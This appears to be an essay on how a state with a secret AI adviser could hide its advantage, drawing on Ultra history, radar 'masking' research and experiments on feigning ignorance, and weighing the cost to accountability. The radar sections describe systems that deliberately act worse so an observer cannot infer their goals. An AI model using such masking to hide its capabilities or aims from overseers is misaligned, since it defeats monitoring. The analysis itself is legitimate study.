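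Hinting that the source is a spy works less well for advice than it did for codebreaking, because a neighbour on guard against spies lets out less information for the adviser to use. The holder could instead say that it uses a commercial AI model, which would probably be true. This cover would survive some leaks, because an official who lets slip that "the AI suggested it" reveals nothing new. But it points the neighbour towards AI as the explanation. The neighbour can also buy the same model, describe the gas dispute to it and see whether it suggests anything as good.

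### Spreading the advice

A holder can also take a little help on many decisions instead of a lot of help on a few. Suppose it would normally succeed half the time, and the adviser adds *G* successes over *n* decisions. Luck alone makes the number of successes vary with a standard deviation of √*n*/2, so the extra successes stand out by

*z* = 2*G*/√*n*.

Six extra successes in 20 decisions raise the success rate to 80 per cent (*z* = 2.7), which is hard to attribute to luck, while the same six in 500 decisions raise it to only 51.2 per cent (*z* = 0.5), which is unremarkable. The trade ministry in the earlier example was at risk because it used the adviser's full help in all 150 of its customs disputes.

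Investors can also hide their decisions by splitting up their investments, delaying information about them or trading in "dark pools", which are private exchanges. Lourenço, Mattila and colleagues (2020) mention these methods in *How to Protect Your Privacy?*, which considers a competitor who watches an investor's trades to learn the investor's beliefs about the market.

States have fewer opportunities to spread the advice across many small decisions. A government can't settle a border in 500 small steps, and six customs disputes may be worth much less than one good gas contract. Small decisions also involve many officials. If several hundred of them receive the advice, the government has to tell them all about the AI or find another way to make them follow instructions they may not understand.

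### Waiting for an excuse

Noor and Payró (2026) model a predator creeping towards its prey through a forest. In each period, nature may make a noise, and the predator observes whether it does before deciding whether to take a step. The prey hears only noise and has to decide whether to be vigilant. The predator can hide its steps by moving when nature is already making noise.

A holder could also wait for a public event that would seem to explain its decision. If the adviser recommends a tougher line on gas, the government could announce it just after gas prices rise, when any government might have done the same. This disguises the timing of a decision better than its quality, because the neighbour will still find out how good the terms were.

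Waiting for a plausible excuse is riskier when the adviser's lead is short. If an excuse comes along in one month out of four, the average wait is three months. An adviser with a 50 per cent chance of keeping its lead for a year has about a 16 per cent chance of losing it in that time. The recommendation may also go out of date. A decrypted message about a convoy was worthless once the ships had docked, though advice on a long-running dispute might stay useful for a few months.

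### Radars that act dumb

*Masking* means deliberately choosing worse actions so that an observer cannot infer how the actor makes decisions. The most detailed work on it concerns cognitive radars, which adjust their signals in response to a target's movements. A target that works out the radar's objective can jam it more effectively. *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) examines how the radar can prevent this by "acting dumb".

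Their observer uses a test that economists developed for shoppers. Suppose tea costs 1 and coffee costs 2, and a shopper buys one tea and two coffees for 5. Two teas and one coffee would have cost only 4, so the shopper seems to prefer the first basket. The next day the prices are reversed, and the shopper buys two teas and one coffee for 5, although the first basket would have cost 4. No consistent set of preferences can explain both purchases.

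The general version is Afriat's theorem. Let *α*ₜ be the prices on day *t* and *β*ₜ the basket that the shopper buys. The purchases are consistent with maximizing some utility, or measure of satisfaction, if and only if there are positive numbers *u*ₜ and *λ*ₜ such that, for every pair of days *s* and *t*,

*u*ₛ ≤ *u*ₜ + *λ*ₜ *α*ₜ · (*β*ₛ − *β*ₜ).

Here *u*ₜ is the value of the basket and *λ*ₜ is the value of a little extra money that day. For a radar, the target's manoeuvres replace prices and the radar's signals replace baskets. If the numbers exist, the observer concludes that the radar is optimizing something and can list the goals that would explain its behaviour.

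To mask its goal, the radar first calculates its best responses and the margin by which its true goal passes the test. It then chooses how much of that margin to remove and looks for the responses that remove that much with the smallest total loss of performance. The true goal ends up at the edge of the observer's list, or just off it.

When the observer's measurements are noisy, the radar instead minimizes

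(performance lost) − *λ* × (probability that the test rejects its true goal),

where *λ* is now the importance it gives to confusing the observer. The same three researchers published numbers for this version in *Meta-Cognition. An Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Cognitive Radars* (2022). They simulated 20 rounds against a detector set to a 5 per cent significance level.

| Importance of confusing the observer (*λ*) | Detector's error probability | Radar's loss |
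|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.043 |
| 10,000 | 0.74 | 0.077 |
| 100,000 | 0.93 | 0.050 |

The losses don't rise steadily, probably because the search method finds good responses but not always the best ones. They are also small. With the paper's settings, a radar that always responded optimally would earn about 1.17 a round on average. A loss of 0.043 is less than 4 per cent of that if it applies to each round, and about 0.2 per cent if it is the total for all 20.

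Masking can cause a larger loss than this. Against a detector with a 20 per cent significance level, the loss reached 0.4 at the highest setting. The deviation required also depends on what the radar is hiding. In *How Can a Cognitive Radar Mask Its Cognition?* (2021), an earlier paper by the same researchers, hiding one goal took about a tenth of the deviation needed to hide another. If the radar optimises only for confusing the observer, it gives the same response in every round, whatever the target does.

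### Why a holder would pay more

The researchers state that their radar results assume an observer who does not expect masking, and they leave the case of one who does to later work. That case matters a great deal here, because a rival that has read about Ultra will expect a state with a secret advantage to hide it. Lourenço and colleagues point out that if an action fits no possible belief, an adversary may realize that somebody is concealing something. A radar that fails the shopper's test completely may raise the same suspicion, because its behaviour fits no possible goal.

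The radar also has to know which test the observer is using. *Fisher Information Approach for Masking the Sensing Plan* (Jain, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that depends less on the test. Fisher information measures how much an observation reveals about an unknown quantity, and it limits how precise an unbiased estimate can be. If each action carries half as much information, an observer needs about twice as many actions to reach the same precision. Changing a simulated radar's behaviour to reduce the information in its actions confused the observer more than making the radar as random as possible, but it also raised the radar's operating costs.

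A more basic difficulty is that the radar's disguise conceals its goal, whereas a holder needs to conceal how good its decisions are. The error probability in the table is the chance that the radar's true goal fails the test. An observer who tested every possible goal might find another that passed, and so still recognize a sophisticated radar while misjudging its purpose. That mistake would protect a radar from some kinds of jamming, but a holder gains little if its neighbour detects an excellent adviser and is wrong only about what the government wants.

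*Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), also by Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, comes closer to the holder's problem. Here the observer already knows the radar's goal and tries to work out the limit on its resources. The radar hides this limit by acting as though the limit were slightly different, and to hide it better, the radar has to depart further from the real limit.

The holder gives up little by masking in these simulations, partly because a small change in a signal can make an action fail a test of consistency. It must give up more to fool a rival that counts successes. If ordinary governments succeed half the time and the adviser raises the holder's rate to 80 per cent, the holder can look like a state that succeeds 60 per cent of the time only by lowering its own rate to 60 per cent, which loses two-thirds of what the adviser adds.

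### Staying within ordinary abilities

A player can also hide a special ability by never doing anything that requires it. *Deception in Differential Games* (Shishika, Von Moll and colleagues, 2024) studies two attackers trying to reach a circle that a defender guards with a rotating gun turret. The attackers are either both slow or both fast, and the defender doesn't know which. Unlike the observer in the radar papers, the defender knows that slow movement may be a trick and can choose its own strategy.

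From some starting positions, the turret has to decide which way to turn first. The numbers are the attackers who get through.

| | Slow attackers | Fast attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Turret turns aggressively | 0 | 2 |
| Turret turns cautiously | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the turret must commit to a direction at the start and assigns probability *q* to the attackers being fast. The expected number of attackers who get through is then 2*q* if it turns aggressively and one if it turns cautiously, so it should turn aggressively when *q* is below one half. If the attackers are fast but have kept *q* that low, both will get through. In the full game the turret can change direction as it gets more information, but Shishika and colleagues show that from certain positions the attackers can still force it to guess.

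The attackers do this with what the paper calls an information-limiting strategy. If *A*₁, …, *A*ₘ are the sets of actions open to each possible type of player, the strategy satisfies two conditions:

1. Every action belongs to all of the sets, so any type could have taken it.
2. Every type would choose the same action in the same situation.

In the game, this means that fast attackers never exceed the slow attackers' top speed, and steer exactly as slow attackers would.

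For a holder, the first condition means using only plans that capable human advisers could have proposed. The second means using the plan those advisers would have chosen, so the AI adds nothing until the holder drops the disguise. Holding back the AI's advice might be worthwhile before a single great crisis, but it would waste a lead that was about to expire.

A holder could keep the first condition and drop the second by choosing the best plan a human might have thought of. Suppose human advisers would be equally likely to make any of four opening offers, and the AI always picks the best one. No single offer would look strange, but a rival able to recognize the best offer would find each choice four times as likely from a holder with an AI as from one with human advisers, and five such choices in a row about 1,000 times as likely. The rival would therefore learn the secret only gradually,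 as with a partially revealing strategy.

The holder's most useful disguise for advice is probably to reject only the recommendations that no human would have made, because a rival can seldom tell which offer was the best. The rejected recommendations could be the most valuable ones, though. The professional Go players who lost to Master were struck by how foreign its moves were, and an adviser confined to familiar moves would be weaker.

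### How well people feign ignorance

Leaders would have to carry out any of these disguises, and experiments suggest that many people find it hard to hold back from using what they know. *Feigning ignorance for long-term gains* (Lee, 2023) tested this with a two-stage game of hide-and-seek. As Wang describes it, some seekers can see where the hider is before they choose. Finding the hider benefits the seeker in both stages, but the hider can decide to stop playing after the first. An informed seeker should therefore behave like an uninformed one when the first stage is worth little, and wait for the second.

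Suppose there are four hiding places and half of all seekers are informed. If informed seekers always go to the right place, a hider who is found at once should raise their estimate of the chance that the seeker is informed from 50 to 80 per cent. If informed seekers instead choose at random, as uninformed seekers do, the hider learns nothing from being found about whether the seeker is informed.

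Lee reports that a "substantial share" of the informed players failed to feign ignorance, although doing so would have benefited them. Misunderstanding the risk doesn't explain this, because they mostly predicted their opponents' suspicion correctly. They improved only moderately with practice. The players who did hide their knowledge also had accurate beliefs, and mostly responded well. A government could therefore understand why it should hold back and still take the tempting gain, perhaps more readily with an election approaching.

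People can also overdo concealment. Meléndez-Jiménez, Ponti and colleagues had people play versions of the Chinos Game, a parlour game in which players guess in turn. In one version the last player to guess correctly wins, so early players should choose guesses that reveal nothing about their private information, but they tried to mislead later players instead. Consistently misleading guesses can be very informative to anyone who notices the pattern.

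People pretend much better when pretending is the whole task. In *Pretending not to know reveals a capacity for model-based self-simulation*, Mazor, Firestone and Phillips (2025) asked 1,001 adults to play Battleship, where players search for hidden ships on a grid, or Hangman, where they guess the letters of a hidden word. Each person played five ordinary games and five in which they could see the answer but had to play as if they couldn't. They earned bonus money for convincing others.

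Pretenders took about as many guesses as real players to finish Battleship, 15.8 compared with 16.1. They also made sensible mistakes, such as sometimes firing at a neighbouring square after hitting both squares of a small boat, as if checking for a larger ship. Other participants then watched replays and tried to spot the pretenders. They were right 51 per cent of the time in both games, no better than chance.

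Statistical analysis did better. A simple program that considered only the players' speed, the quality of their guesses and the number of irrational guesses was right 72 per cent of the time in Battleship and 60 per cent in Hangman. Some pretenders over-acted. Real Battleship players chose about 0.11 seconds faster when they were about to hit a ship than when they were about to miss. For pretenders the difference was 0.29 seconds.

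Pretenders' results were also too regular. Luck makes real games vary, but pretenders kept producing what they thought was a typical game. In Battleship, the standard deviation in their number of misses was 1.6, compared with 2.6 in real games. A government that staged its own failures might make the same mistake, losing about as often as a normal state but without the long runs of good or bad luck.

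Knowing the answer also made it hard for pretenders to imagine not knowing it. When shown "_A_A_A" as the partly revealed name of a fruit, 90 per cent of real players next guessed B or N, the missing letters of "banana", compared with only 29 per cent of pretenders who knew the word was "papaya". Leaders who have read the AI's recommendation may be just as bad at judging what they would have done without it.

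These people were pretending in short games with clear rules. A government would have to pretend for years, which would give a rival more data. A program that judged each game correctly 60 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would be right roughly 85 per cent of the time by taking the majority verdict over 25 games.

A holder could make real mistakes instead of faking them. It could keep a team of human advisers who don't know about the AI, and draw lots to decide whose plan to follow. If the AI's plans succeed 80 per cent of the time and the team's 50 per cent, following the team two times in three gives an overall success rate of 60 per cent. By the earlier calculation, a rival would then need about 153 decisions to detect the difference, instead of 15. The team's failures would have the timing and variety of human failures, and the government could compare the two sets of results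 to learn how good its AI was. But leaders would have to follow the team's plan whenever it was drawn, even though they expected it to be worse, and the behaviour of Lee's players suggests that some would refuse.

### Orders without reasons

A disguise that works on a rival can also mislead people on the holder's own side. Arthur Harris, who commanded the Royal Air Force's bombers, received conclusions drawn from Ultra without being told their source. The historian Frederick Taylor argues that this affected how Harris saw the 1944 orders to bomb German oil plants. Harris dismissed such targets as a "panacea" and preferred to keep bombing cities. He didn't know that the people who favoured oil were reading German reports of the damage.

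Harris had already scorned plans to cripple Germany by destroying a single industry, such as ball bearings, so he might have resisted even if he had known the source. But a commander who receives a conclusion without its source has no good way to weigh it against personal experience. The problem could be worse with advice, because officials can sometimes support a secret fact with other evidence, while an odd recommendation may have little to support it except the track record of the system that produced it.

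Crediting the advice to a talented minister partly solves this, because subordinates will follow a minister who keeps being right. But they may then follow the minister just as faithfully on matters the AI never considered. And if they don't know why a plan should work, they can't tell when changed circumstances have made it a bad one.

Disguising the source also makes it harder for allies to judge the advice. When Churchill credited a warning to an invented agent, Stalin could not judge how reliable it was. An ally that joins a risky negotiating strategy because it trusts the holder's foreign minister may be trusting judgement the minister doesn't have. The ally may also be sharing secrets that the holder feeds into an AI without the ally's consent. If the ally found out, it might doubt everything else the holder had told it.

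### Who answers for the decisions

Democrats in Congress asked the White House to preserve the president's conversations with Grok, but they knew to ask only because an official had revealed them. If the AI adviser were well hidden, legislators would not know that any records existed. They could question the minister about a failed negotiation without learning that the minister had followed an AI's advice, or whether anyone had tested the AI.

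Voters would also reward and punish the wrong people. They might make a foreign minister prime minister because of the AI's results, and learn how good the minister's own judgement was only when the AI was unavailable. After a disaster they might remove the minister, but the successor would keep consulting the same AI. If the AI had a consistent fault, such as underestimating how angry a humiliated neighbouring country becomes, elections would do little to correct it.

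Disguising the source of an idea is more serious if the government also hides the reasons for it. Leaders already deliver speeches that other people wrote, and few voters feel deceived. If the AI proposes a gas offer and the minister can defend it with arguments that are true and sufficient, parliament can still debate the offer on its merits, so concealing who proposed it seems a fairly small deception.

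Disguising the source is a bigger problem when the minister can't follow the AI's reasoning, or when the real reasons would expose the AI. The government then has to invent reasons, and parliament debates those instead. The AI could write persuasive ones, but they may not be why it recommended the plan, and a leader who accepts them may be misled along with everyone else. A rule that leaders act only on advice they can explain honestly would reduce this danger. It would fit well with using only plans that a human could have proposed, but it would also rule out some of the AI's best ideas.

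The losses from masking also fall on particular people. If the government deliberately gives way over a fishing boundary to protect its adviser, some of its own fishermen lose part of their income. Nobody can tell them the reason, so they can't object to it, and they may vote out a minister who could have won the dispute.

A government could limit these harms by telling a small committee of legislators with security clearance about the AI, as many countries do with intelligence operations. The committee could check that somebody was testing the AI, and could set limits on deliberate losses. Each extra member would make a leak a little more likely. The government could also keep a full record and publish it once rivals had equally good advisers, which might take a few years. Britain waited until 1974 to admit that it had broken Enigma, and by then many of the people responsible for wartime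 decisions were dead.
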